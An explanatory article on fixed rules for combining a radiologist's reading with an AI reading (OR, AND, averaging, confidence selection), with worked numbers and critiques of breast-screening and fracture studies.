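# Fixed rules for combining a human reading with an AI reading: OR, AND, score averaging and confidence-based selection

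## What the rules do and how they are judged

A fixed combination rule turns two judgements of the same case, one from a person and one from an AI system, into a single decision. Radiologists call anyone who judges an image a reader, and the term now includes the software. Each reader judges the case without the other's answer. Whoever runs the service chooses the rule beforehand, and no person looks at the case again after the two readings.

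The OR rule gives a positive result if at least one reader says positive, and the AND rule only if both do. Score averaging takes a weighted mean of the two readers' graded scores and compares it with a cut-off. Confidence-based selection uses the answer of whichever reader is surer about the case. Most of the evidence on these rules comes from breast screening, though researchers have also tried them on fractures, image recognition, diagnosis and fact-checking.

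Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, finds nothing suspicious and decides not to call the woman back ("no recall"). Software analyses the same image and returns a risk score of 10, high enough to count as a flag. In the screening programme studied in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the score was 10, they met with a programme director to decide what to do next. This further human decision on a disputed case is called arbitration. A fixed rule replaces arbitration by using only the radiologist's "no" and the score of 10 to determine whether the woman is recalled.

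The choice of rule matters more when the readers disagree more often. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* makes this point about recall rates and workload, and adds that real data on disagreement between AI and humans are still scarce.

### Measuring one reader

A reader who answers yes or no can miss a case or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader calls negative. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives counts for mammography from the Million Women Study, a large British cohort. Mammograms were positive for 629 of the 726 women with breast cancer, a sensitivity of 86.6%, and negative for 117,744 of the 121,629 women without it, a specificity of 96.8%.

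The two can be merged into one figure, the share of all answers that are right, but that figure is close to useless for a rare disease. Mammography gave the right answer for 96.7% of the women in those counts, whereas a reader who called every woman healthy would have been right for 99.4% while missing every cancer.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is correct among people whose true state is already known. Altman and Bland (1994) explain in *Statistics Notes* that a patient with a result instead needs to know how likely that result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the same for negative results. In the Million Women counts, 629 of 4,514 positive mammograms belonged to women with cancer, so the positive predictive value was 13.9%. The negative predictive value was 99.9%.

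Both depend heavily on prevalence, the share of the people examined who are ill (0.6% in those counts). The medical textbook *Clinical Methods* (1990), edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the patients are ill, 90% of its positive results are correct. If 5% are ill, that falls to 32%, because healthy people so outnumber the ill that most of the positive results come from them.

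AI systems usually give a score, and somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* used a threshold of 35, which gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78. A lower threshold finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. *Clinical Methods* points out that as long as the scores of ill and healthy people overlap, moving the threshold can raise sensitivity only by lowering specificity, and vice versa.

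A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of these trade-offs by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The cut-off of 35 is one point on such a curve, with a false-alarm rate of 0.22 and a sensitivity of 0.80. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a reader who separates ill from healthy patients perfectly.

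Thresholds also matter for a fair comparison of two readers, because a reader can raise their sensitivity just by calling more cases positive. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* therefore set the AI threshold at 10.5, where the software's sensitivity matched the human average. At that threshold the AI wrongly recalled 107 breasts (87.9% specificity), and the average human reader wrongly recalled 184 (79.2%). Thresholds like 10.5 and 35 are specific to the software and images used, so a clinic can't simply copy them.

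Human readers also have thresholds, but nobody can set them directly. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, note that these thresholds vary with the person, the prevalence of the disease, and the reader's view of the costs and benefits. The variation can be large. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, had five experts read the same 1,256 chest films for signs of tuberculosis. One called 50 films positive and another called 100. One expert's first reading missed 22% of the films that the same expert called positive some months later. A figure for "human sensitivity" is therefore an average over readers and occasions.

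If a combination rule finds more cases but also raises more false alarms, that alone is weak evidence that the rule helps, because lowering the AI's threshold does the same without a human. The goal is complementarity, a combined result better than either reader alone. On an ROC plot, this is a point above both readers' curves, which neither could reach by moving a threshold.

### Two calls, four cells, four rules

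Suppose now that both readers have given a yes/no answer, or call. Every case falls into one of four cells.

| | AI positive | AI negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Human positive** | both positive | human only positive |
| **Human negative** | AI only positive | both negative |

Yerushalmy described the same four patterns in 1947 for one reader using two X-ray techniques. A person with two positive results was probably positive, and a person with two negative results was probably negative. If the results differed, the person's status was "undetermined", and if the two techniques deserved equal weight, there was no way to tell which was right. With only two results, the way to resolve this was to treat one technique as the standard and count every disagreement as an error of the other.

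A rule for combining two yes/no calls assigns "positive" or "negative" to each of the four cells. There are sixteen such rules, but most make little sense. If both readers do better than guessing, it would be odd to overrule them when they agree. That fixes two cells and leaves the two discordant ones, where the calls differ. Each of these can be assigned either way, so four rules remain.

| Rule | Human only positive | AI only positive |
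|---|---|---|
| Human alone | positive | negative |
| AI alone | negative | positive |
| OR | positive | positive |
| AND | negative | negative |

Yerushalmy's appointed standard corresponds to one of the first two rows. (Strictly, there are more than four rules if one allows chance. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe a method that declares a random share of the discordant cases positive in order to keep error rates within set limits. Its drawback is that two people with identical results may get different diagnoses.)

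In the table, OR differs from "human alone" only in the cell for cases that the AI alone flags, and AND differs from it only in the cell for cases that the human alone flags. So a clinic that relies on its radiologists and is considering adding AI by one of these rules needs to know how many people are in the one cell where that rule differs, and how many of them are ill.

Cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree can include both cancers and harmless lesions. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* looked at breast lesions that radiologists had graded on BI-RADS, the standard breast imaging scale, where 4A means low suspicion and 4B and 4C mean higher suspicion. In 16 cases the radiologist chose 4A but the AI score was 35 or higher, and 7 of these were cancers. Of the 41 lesions graded 4B or 4C with an AI score below 35, 8 were cancers. Following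 the AI's low scores in those 41 cases would have spared 33 women a false alarm but missed the 8 cancers. These proportions won't apply to ordinary screening, where cancer is far less common, because all these lesions had already looked suspicious to a radiologist.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) sorted scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, into the same cells and followed patients who had a second scan. Where only the AI had been positive at first, both readers were positive on the second scan in 30.8% of cases. Where only the radiologist had been positive, both were positive in 14.6% and both were negative in 54.2%. The difference between 30.8% and 14.6% could be due to chance. A later scan is also weak evidence about an earlier one, since clots form and dissolve. The radiologists seem to have known the AI's result and overridden it, so the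 readings were probably not independent. Still, neither reader was clearly right every time the two disagreed.

### Where the names come from

The OR and AND rules are older than AI readers. Statisticians studied them for pairs of diagnostic tests, under the names "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". When the two tests disagree, OR takes the positive result and AND takes the negative one. *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (Marshall, 1989) covers both rules, as does Margaret Pepe's textbook on the statistics of medical tests. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) relays Pepe's account.

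The names may well predate Marshall. *Clinical Methods* uses them for the case where a doctor repeats a laboratory test and gets a different result. Its table of the two rules, *Rules for Repeating Laboratory Tests* (1990), draws on a 1982 paper by Politser. *Clinical Guidelines for Using Two Dichotomous Tests* (Hershey, Cebul and Williams, 1986) compared ten strategies for a doctor with two yes/no tests. The strategies differed partly in their criterion for treating a patient when the results disagree.

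The same two rules have other names. Fanshawe and colleagues list "Any+" and "Both+", and Etzioni, Kooperberg, Pepe and colleagues (2003), in *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer*, use the term "logic rules". Mastrianni and colleagues, who apply the theory to radiologists and AI, write "rule-in" for believe the positive and "rule-out" for believe the negative. In their rule-out set-up, the AI goes first, and the radiologist never sees the cases it scores as negative. If the radiologist reads the remaining cases just as before, the final decisions are the same as under the AND rule, but the radiologist has fewer images to read.

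### What averaging and confidence need

Yes/no calls discard information. A radiologist who was nearly sure and one who was wavering both record "positive", and an AI score barely over the threshold counts the same as the highest possible score. Averaging and confidence-based selection try to use this information, so they need more than a yes/no call from each reading.

Suppose the human puts the probability of disease at 0.70, the AI puts it at 0.10, and each calls a case positive above 0.50. The human then calls the case positive and the AI calls it negative, so OR gives a positive result and AND gives a negative one. The equal-weight average is 0.40, which is positive if the threshold for the average is 0.30 and negative if it is 0.50. Confidence-based selection gives a negative result because the AI is 90% sure of a no, while the human is only 70% sure of a yes.

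Averaging requires a graded answer from the human, not just a yes or no. It also requires a common scale for the two scores (a BI-RADS category and a software score of 35 can't be averaged directly), a weight for each reader and a threshold for the result. Broemeling combines the graded ratings of two mammogram readers into a risk score, the estimated chance of disease given both ratings. Estimating that chance requires past cases with known outcomes.

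Mastrianni and colleagues plot the radiologist's score on one axis and the AI's on the other. The two thresholds divide the plane into four rectangular regions, which are the same four cells as before. OR counts three of these regions as positive, and AND counts one. Averaging divides the plane with a single slanting line, so it can change the result even where the readers agree. For example, two scores of 0.45 are both negative at a threshold of 0.50, but their average is positive at a threshold of 0.40.

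Confidence-based selection needs no weights, but both readers must state their confidence in every case, and those statements must mean the same thing. They do if both readers are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 cases to which a well-calibrated reader gives a 20% chance of disease, about 20 turn out to have it. Without calibration, the rule favors overconfident readers. If an AI system reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time, the rule would choose its reading in nearly every disagreement with a doctor who reports 85% and is right 85% of the time.

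### Two example readers

The rules are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same numbers. This example uses 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, a prevalence of 1%. The human reader and the AI each work alone. Both have a sensitivity of 0.80, but the human has a specificity of 0.95 and the AI has a specificity of 0.90.

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
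| Ill people missed | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms (of 9,900 healthy people) | 495 | 990 |
| Healthy people cleared | 9,405 | 8,910 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 7.5% |

The numbers are invented, though the human's positive predictive value happens to match that of mammography in the Million Women counts. If the clinic could keep only one reader, it should keep the human, who finds as many ill people as the AI with half the false alarms. Whether the AI can still add something depends on how correlated the two readers' errors are. The table doesn't show how many of the 80 ill people the human finds are also among the 80 the AI finds, or how many healthy people both readers flag by mistake.

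## Positive if either reader says so: the OR rule

The human in the example finds 80 ill people and the AI finds 80. Added together that makes 160, although there are only 100 ill people, because anyone whom both readers found has gone into the sum twice. Subtracting those people once leaves everyone whom at least one reader found, and these are the people the OR rule calls positive. In shares rather than counts:

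OR sensitivity = human sensitivity + AI sensitivity − share of ill people both readers find

The same counting works for healthy people:

OR false-alarm rate = human false-alarm rate + AI false-alarm rate − share of healthy people both readers flag

Both formulas are exact, whatever the readers are like, but they need the overlap, which the readers' separate accuracy figures leave open.

A common shortcut is to assume that the readers err independently, so that the AI is as likely to miss an ill person whom the human caught as one whom the human missed. The shared part is then the product of the two rates. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gives the resulting combined sensitivity as the sum of the two sensitivities minus their product, and the combined specificity as the product of the two specificities. For the example readers, the sensitivity is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.96 and the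 specificity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The clinic finds 96 of the 100 ill people, up from 80 with the human alone, and its false alarms rise from 495 to about 1,436.

### How overlap eats the gain

The two readers may not be independent. Each example reader finds 80 of the 100 ill people and misses 20, so the number that both find can range from 60, if they miss entirely different people, to 80, if they miss the same people.

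| Ill people both readers find | Found under OR (of 100) | Gain over the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (least possible) | 100 | 20 |
| 64 (independent) | 96 | 16 |
| 75 | 85 | 5 |
| 80 (complete overlap) | 80 | 0 |

The third row is the most worrying. Suppose most cases of the disease are obvious to any competent reader and the rest are faint. Both readers then catch the same 75 people, and each catches 5 more that the other misses. A clinic that expected to find 96 people would find 85.

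False alarms have limits too. They are highest when the readers never flag the same healthy person, so that their false alarm rates add up, an upper limit that Broemeling takes from Pepe's textbook. For the example readers, that means 1,485 false alarms. They are lowest when the AI flags every healthy person the human flags, which leaves the AI's own total of 990. Overlap between the readers therefore reduces false alarms among the healthy, but it also reduces the number of ill people detected. Mastrianni and colleagues find the same pattern when they vary the correlation and trace the whole ROC curve.

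Fanshawe and colleagues include the overlap in the formula as a correlation, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones. For two readers who each have a sensitivity of 0.80, the OR sensitivity is 0.96 minus 0.16 times the correlation among ill people. The 75 shared cases correspond to a correlation of about 0.69.

That value is plausible. Fanshawe and colleagues work through data on a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90. If the two tests erred independently, calling a patient positive when either test was positive should have given a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81. In fact the second test found no more cancers, because it missed the same one of the ten that the first had missed. It added 48 false alarms among the 1,299 people without cancer, lowering the specificity to 0.86.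 The correlation was 0.67 among the people with cancer and 0.48 among the others. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and the results of a repeated test probably overlap more than those of a radiologist and a piece of software. But the example shows how far the independence formula can overstate the gain in sensitivity.

### Why the AI's false alarms set the price

In the independent case, the AI adds 16 ill people and about 941 healthy people to those called positive, which is about 59 extra false alarms for each extra ill person found.

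The ratio is so lopsided because the human missed only 20 ill people but cleared 9,405 healthy ones. The AI flags four-fifths of the 20 and a tenth of the 9,405. Even an AI that never missed a case would add only 4 more ill people, while one with half the false-alarm rate would spare about 470 healthy people. When a disease is rare, the number of false alarms per extra case found depends mostly on how often the AI flags healthy people. The positive predictive value falls from 13.9% for the human alone to 6.3% under the OR rule, and fewer than 2 in 100 of the people whom only the AI flags are ill. If both readers flag the same 75 ill people, rather than the same 64, the AI adds only 5 cases with the same 941 false alarms, or 188 false alarms per extra case.

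The results are quite different when the disease is common. Among 100 ill and 100 healthy people, with the same two independent readers, the AI still finds 16 more ill people but now adds only 9 or 10 false alarms.

A clinic can reduce the number of false alarms per extra ill person found by raising the AI's threshold. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the AI's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%. The AI then finds 12 extra ill people and adds 188 false alarms, or about 16 false alarms per extra person found instead of 59. Compared with the original setting, the clinic misses 4 of the 16 extra ill people but avoids four-fifths of the extra false alarms.

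In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, a screening site used AI as an extra reader alongside the usual two humans. In two pilots, the AI flagged about 11% of cases for another look. The site moved to a stricter threshold before live use because of its workload, and the share fell to 7.4%. Across all three phases, the AI flagged 2,606 cases. Human reviewers checked these cases and recalled 70 more women, which led to 24 more cancers being found. A strict OR rule has no such review, so it could have recalled as many as 2,606.

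The OR rule saves little reading time because the second reader can skip only the cases that the first reader called positive. If the AI reads first in the example, it flags 1,070 people and leaves 8,930 for the human. The calculation also assumes that the human reads as before, but Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to change their recall thresholds once such a device is in use. A radiologist who relies on the software to catch faint cases may call fewer of them, which would reduce the gain.

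### Adding a third reader, and a fourth

When a clinic adds another AI system under the OR rule, the new reader can turn a negative result into a positive one but not the reverse, so the number of false alarms can only stay the same or rise. The number of true cases detected can't fall either, but it soon levels off because few missed cases remain to be found.

Suppose the clinic adds AI systems with the same accuracy as the first, and all the readers err independently:

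| Readers under OR | Ill people found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 495 |
| Human and one AI | 96 | 1,436 |
| Human and two AIs | 99.2 | 2,282 |
| Human and three AIs | 99.8 | 3,044 |

Adding the second AI system produces about 265 more false alarms for each extra ill person found, and adding the third produces nearly 1,200. By then, almost no ill people are left to find, while most healthy people could still be flagged by mistake.

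Assuming independence inflates the sensitivity in these figures, especially for two programs trained to do the same job. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* tested BoneView and RBfracture on emergency X-rays. Their sensitivities were 0.893 and 0.872, and their specificities 0.885 and 0.892. Combined, they reached a sensitivity of 0.920 and a specificity of 0.834, the pattern an OR rule produces. Independent programs would have reached 0.986 and 0.789. By the overlap formula, both programs must have caught the same 84.5% or so of the injuries. Adding RBfracture to BoneView raised sensitivity by under 3 percentage points and lowered specificity by about 5.

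### Hidden hip fractures

Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, applied an either-positive rule to one radiologist's report and one AI reading. The femoral neck is the bone just below the ball of the hip joint. In a non-displaced fracture the broken parts have not shifted, so the crack is easy to overlook on an X-ray. The researchers collected 197 X-rays with such a fracture and 197 control X-rays from patients who had only a bruised pelvis. They sorted the original radiology reports into positive, negative and doubtful, then ran the AI software, BoneView, on the same images. BoneView marked a fracture as positive when its confidence was above 90% and doubtful when it was between 50% and 90%.

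| | Positive | Doubtful | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **197 fractures:** radiologists | 160 | 22 | 15 |
| **197 fractures:** AI | 189 | 6 | 2 |
| **197 controls:** radiologists | 0 | 6 | 191 |
| **197 controls:** AI | 1 | 8 | 188 |

The OR rule counts a fracture as found if either reader gave a definite positive. It found 195 fractures and missed 2, or 1.0%. The radiologists found 160 and the AI found 189, so both must have found 160 + 189 − 195 = 154. The AI added 35 to the radiologists' total, and the radiologists added 6 to the AI's.

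Those 6 were the fractures that the software had marked as doubtful. The AI alone also missed only 2 outright, so a hospital that sends every doubtful case for a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray examination, would have missed the same 2 fractures with the AI alone. The rule was a large improvement over the radiologists, but compared with the AI it only settled the 6 doubtful cases.

The rule raised one false alarm among the 197 controls, and it came from the AI. But Salzmann and colleagues excluded doubtful readings from their accuracy figures. The software marked 8 controls as doubtful and the radiologists marked 6, with one in common. Counting doubtful readings as positive would bring the total to 13 or 14 false alarms, about 7% of the controls. An emergency department may well want to count them that way, since an untreated hip fracture is dangerous, but the extra false alarms would mean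 more CT scans.

Because the researchers chose the X-rays so that half showed a fracture, the combination's positive predictive value of 99.5% won't apply in an ordinary hospital. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients there have a hidden fracture. The combination would find about 49 of them. The study's confidence interval for the specificity runs from 97.2% to 99.9%, so there would also be between 1 and 27 false alarms. With 27 false alarms, only about two in three positives would be correct.

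The choice of controls also matters. The researchers left out patients with other fractures of the pelvis or leg, and report that the software sometimes had trouble with metal implants and with telling old fractures from new ones. Emergency departments see all of these in a normal week. The two missed fractures may also be an undercount, because the researchers treated the discharge diagnosis as correct and only 62 of the controls had a CT scan the same day. A patient whose fracture everybody overlooked would have gone home with a diagnosis of bruising and could have been included as a control.

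### Pairing one mammogram reader with AI

Breast-screening researchers were combining stored human readings with AI output years before the hip study. People sometimes cite these simulations together as evidence for "AI plus one radiologist", but they did not all use the same rule. If a combination has a higher specificity than either one of its readers, it didn't use an OR rule, because an OR rule keeps every false alarm that either reader raises.

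Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) used the OR rule in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment of Screening Mammograms*, pairing AI programs with the radiologist who had read each mammogram first. According to the abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, they counted a mammogram as abnormal if either the program or the radiologist judged it so. The best program and the first radiologist together reached a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.0%. If 100 of 10,000 women had cancer, this pair would find about 89 of the cancers and raise about 693 false alarms.

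Salim and colleagues also report that this pair found more cancers than the first and second radiologists together. That comparison covers sensitivity but not false alarms.

The simulation in *Role of AI in Breast Screening* (Sharma, 2021) fails the check. It used 40,588 British mammograms and replaced the second radiologist with an AI program called Mia.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
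| First radiologist | 89.4% | 96% |
| AI | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Combined | 95.0% | 96.9% |

The combined specificity is higher than that of either reader. Under OR it could have been 87.2% at best, with at least 5,100 false alarms among the 40,230 women without cancer. The combined result corresponds to about 1,250 false alarms. Arbitration kept the number down. The radiologist and the AI disagreed in 18.1% of cases, whereas the two original radiologists had disagreed in 3%, and in Sharma's flow chart, every disagreement goes to a further human decision. *Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?* (Ridley, 2020), a news report on an earlier presentation of the same work, describes the same procedure.

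The published figures are too inconsistent to work out what OR would have done on these mammograms. Those sensitivities and specificities allow for disagreement between the two readers on about 7,100 women at most, but Sharma counts 7,333 disagreements. The specificities may come from a smaller group of women.

A later, larger study by the same team included arbitration in its simulation without having anyone reread the images. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) used 275,900 cases from Britain and Hungary. When the AI disagreed with the first radiologist, they used the arbitration decision made at the time. If there had been no arbitration, they used the second radiologist's opinion, which in those cases matched the first's.

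In this simulation, a woman whom both radiologists had cleared is never recalled, even if the AI flagged her. Cancers that only the AI caught therefore don't count as detected, although catching them is the main reason to adopt an OR rule. At the British sites, simulated sensitivity was slightly lower with the AI (83.9%) than with two radiologists (86.1%), but the AI figure relies on past human decisions and doesn't test the OR rule. Fresh arbitration can also miss cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators overruled many wrong AI recalls but also some correct ones.

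Ridley reports that the 40,588-mammogram study had no data on interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds. If the AI spotted a cancer that both radiologists missed, the study would have counted the woman as healthy and the AI's correct flag as a false alarm. Any study that takes its list of cancers from past human readings will understate the benefit of an OR rule in this way.

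A smaller study from China also fails the specificity check. In *Evaluation of the Combination of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessments*, Wan, Tong and colleagues (2022) studied architectural distortion, where breast tissue is pulled out of shape without a visible lump. Their test set had 36 cancers and 18 benign cases. A general radiologist with little mammography experience had a sensitivity of 86.1% and a specificity of 55.5%, and the AI had 80.6% and 61.1%. Together they reached 91.7% and 72.2%, higher than either reader alone on both measures.

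Wan and colleagues describe this as a combination of yes/no decisions, but none of the four rules for combining two such decisions can raise both sensitivity and specificity. OR can't raise specificity, and AND can't raise sensitivity. The radiologists had also rated each case from 1 to 100 and the software had scored it from 1 to 10, so combining these scores could explain the result. The rise in specificity from the AI's 61.1% to 72.2% is a difference of only two women.

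## Positive only if both readers say so: the AND rule

Under the AND rule, only the people whom both readers flag get a positive result. They are the same people that the OR formulas subtract to avoid counting anyone twice, so the AND formulas need nothing else:

AND sensitivity = share of ill people both readers find

AND false-alarm rate = share of healthy people both readers flag

If the readers err independently, the combined sensitivity and false-alarm rate are each the product of the readers' separate rates. For the example readers, the sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The clinic finds 64 of the 100 ill people and raises about 50 false alarms, whereas the human alone would find 80 and raise 495. The share of positive results that are correct rises from 13.9% to 56%. But 16 ill people whom the human alone would have found get a negative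 result, about one for every 28 false alarms avoided.

As with OR, the number of ill people found depends on how much the readers' misses overlap, but under AND more overlap helps rather than hurts. If the example readers miss entirely different people, the rule misses 40 ill people and finds 60. If they miss the same 20 people, it finds 80, as many as the human alone. In the intermediate case from the OR section, where both readers catch the same 75 people, it finds 5 fewer than the human alone.

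Among healthy people, the rule raises more false alarms when the two readers make the same mistakes. It raises none if they never flag the same healthy person, and 495, as many as the human alone, if the AI flags everyone whom the human wrongly flags. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises the number from 50, the figure for no correlation, to about 179. The ideal AI for this rule therefore agrees with the human about ill people and wrongly flags different healthy people. Mastrianni and colleagues prove this for whole ROC curves.

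The AND rule cannot help a human reader who raises no false alarms. In the hip-fracture study by Salzmann and colleagues, the radiologists rated none of the 197 controls as definitely positive. The rule would have removed no false alarms and missed 6 of the 160 fractures the radiologists found.

### Closing cases before anyone reads them

In rule-out, the sequential form of the AND rule, the clinic closes every AI-negative case as normal and a radiologist reads only the rest. An AI-negative case is negative under AND whatever the radiologist thinks, and the radiologist's reading decides the result of every AI-positive case. Rule-out therefore gives the same decisions as having the radiologist read every case, but only if they judge each remaining image as they would have when reading them all.

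In the example, the AI reads all 10,000 cases first and calls 8,930 negative, of which 8,910 are healthy people and 20 are ill. Those cases are already negative under the AND rule, so the human reads only the other 1,070. If the human read first, the decisions would be the same, but only computer time would be saved.

Mastrianni and colleagues give a formula for the share of cases closed:

Share closed = (1 − prevalence) × AI specificity + prevalence × (1 − AI sensitivity)

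In the example, the share closed is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.893. When a disease is rare, the second term is small, so the share closed is close to the AI's specificity and depends on where the clinic sets the AI's threshold. For this reason, the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* does not average the workload savings from different studies, calling the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* points out, about a design that cut the number of examinations by 38.1%, that reading time may not fall by as much. The remaining images are more suspicious and may well take longer to read.

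Most screening programmes would not accept missing 16 of every 80 cancers that a radiologist would have found, so rule-out normally uses a lenient AI threshold. If a lower threshold raises the AI's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.97 and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 50%, and errors are independent, the clinic finds about 78 ill people and raises about 248 false alarms. It misses 2 or 3 of the people the radiologist would have found instead of 16, still halves the radiologist's false alarms, and saves about half the radiologist's reading.

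At such a threshold the AI would be a very poor reader on its own. In an American study from 2025, the AI at its more lenient threshold caught 94% of the cancers on standard digital mammograms but recalled far more women than the radiologists did (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). As a rule-out device, it would have closed the 58.2% of the 26,693 examinations that it rated low risk (AuntMinnie, *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*). The radiologists could then have found at most 94% of the cancers, because they would not have seen the closed cases. For tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, the AI would have closed 68.1% of cases, and the radiologists could have found at most 89.2% of the cancers.

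### Passing on half of the healthy women

Mastrianni and colleagues tried a lenient threshold on CSAW-CC, a public collection of screening mammograms from 873 women with breast cancer and 7,850 healthy women at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Two radiologists had read each examination, but the researchers used only one radiologist's decisions, to imitate American practice. They counted an examination as positive if cancer was diagnosed within 730 days. By that standard, the radiologist found 66% of the cancers and flagged 11% of the examinations without cancer.

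The researchers then set a commercial AI system to call half of the healthy examinations negative, changed the radiologist's call to "negative" wherever the AI's was negative, and counted again. They split the results by breast density, the share of the breast made up of dense tissue, which can hide a tumour on an X-ray.

| Density | Share of patients | Sensitivity: radiologist alone | Sensitivity: with rule-out | Specificity: radiologist alone | Specificity: with rule-out |
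|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7.5% | 10.5% | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.954 |
| 7.5–22% | 40.5% | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.890 | 0.943 |
| 22–46% | 40% | 0.612 | 0.610 | 0.893 | 0.937 |
| 46–100% | 9% | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.893 | 0.936 |

Among women with a density of 7.5–22%, specificity rose from 0.890 to 0.943, so the false-alarm rate fell from 11.0% to 5.7%. The AI's scores and the radiologist's calls were almost uncorrelated among healthy women (correlation 0.07 across the whole collection). An AI that flags half of the healthy women will therefore also flag about half of the radiologist's false alarms, which is consistent with the fall in the false-alarm rate.

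Sensitivity in the same group fell only from 0.718 to 0.716. One reason is the lenient threshold, which left few cancers on the AI's negative side. The other is that the two readers agreed strongly about cancers, with a correlation of 0.67, so the cancers that the AI closed were mostly ones that the radiologist had missed too. Had the AI closed 4% of the cancers at random, sensitivity would have dropped to 0.689. Mastrianni and colleagues trace the loss in each of the two middle groups to a single case. (They call it a false positive, but only a missed cancer can lower sensitivity.)

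False alarms fell by 61% in the least dense breasts but by only 40% in the densest. The radiologist's sensitivity was also much worse in dense breasts, and an AND rule cannot improve it, because any cancer the radiologist misses is read as negative even if the AI flags it.

A programme could use different thresholds for different breast densities. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* tested this on 99,489 Norwegian examinations that the AI had scored from 1 to 10. Closing every case scored 1–7 would have reduced reading by 70.8% and missed 21 of the 688 screen-detected cancers. Also closing cases scored 8 or 9 for women with the densest breasts would have made little difference, reducing reading by 72.1% and missing 23 cancers.

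In the Swedish data, the AI outperformed the radiologist, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 against 0.85, so the result is weaker evidence that the two readers complement each other. When the AI sent 60% or 80% of the healthy examinations on to the radiologist, the combination beat the radiologist but generally did worse than the AI alone. When the AI sent on only 20%, the combination beat both over part of the ROC curve. On American images with a weaker AI, sending on half of the healthy examinations cut the radiologists' sensitivity from 0.763 to 0.697.

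Past readings are better suited to testing AND than OR. A radiologist had already flagged everyone whom AND would recall, so researchers don't have to guess what a work-up would have shown in women whom only the AI flagged. But the archive doesn't show how the radiologist would have read a shorter list of more suspicious cases. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* that if a simulation leaves the human calls unchanged, adding the AI can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

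### How the losses grow

The most complete counts come from Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They ran Mirai, an open-source program that estimates breast cancer risk, on 114,229 mammograms from one American site, 864 of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. They published the human and AI results at many thresholds, and four rows are enough to show the pattern.

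| Cases closed | Cancers found (of 864) | False recalls | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 716 | 9,176 | – |
| 10% | 714 | 8,583 | about 300 |
| 36% | 686 | 6,732 | 81 |
| 75% | 575 | 3,373 | 41 |

The ratio in the 10% row is very imprecise because it is based on only two lost cancers, but the trend is clear. The lowest-scoring images contain almost no cancer, and each higher-scoring group contains more.

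With 75% of cases closed, the AI had scored 223 cancers as negative. The radiologists had missed 82 of those anyway, so the AND rule lost only the other 141, and counting all 223 as losses would overstate the harm. If the two readers' errors had been independent, the rule would have found 531 cancers rather than 575 and produced about 2,296 false recalls rather than 3,373. Both actual counts were higher because the radiologists and the AI tended to miss the same cancers and raise the same false alarms.

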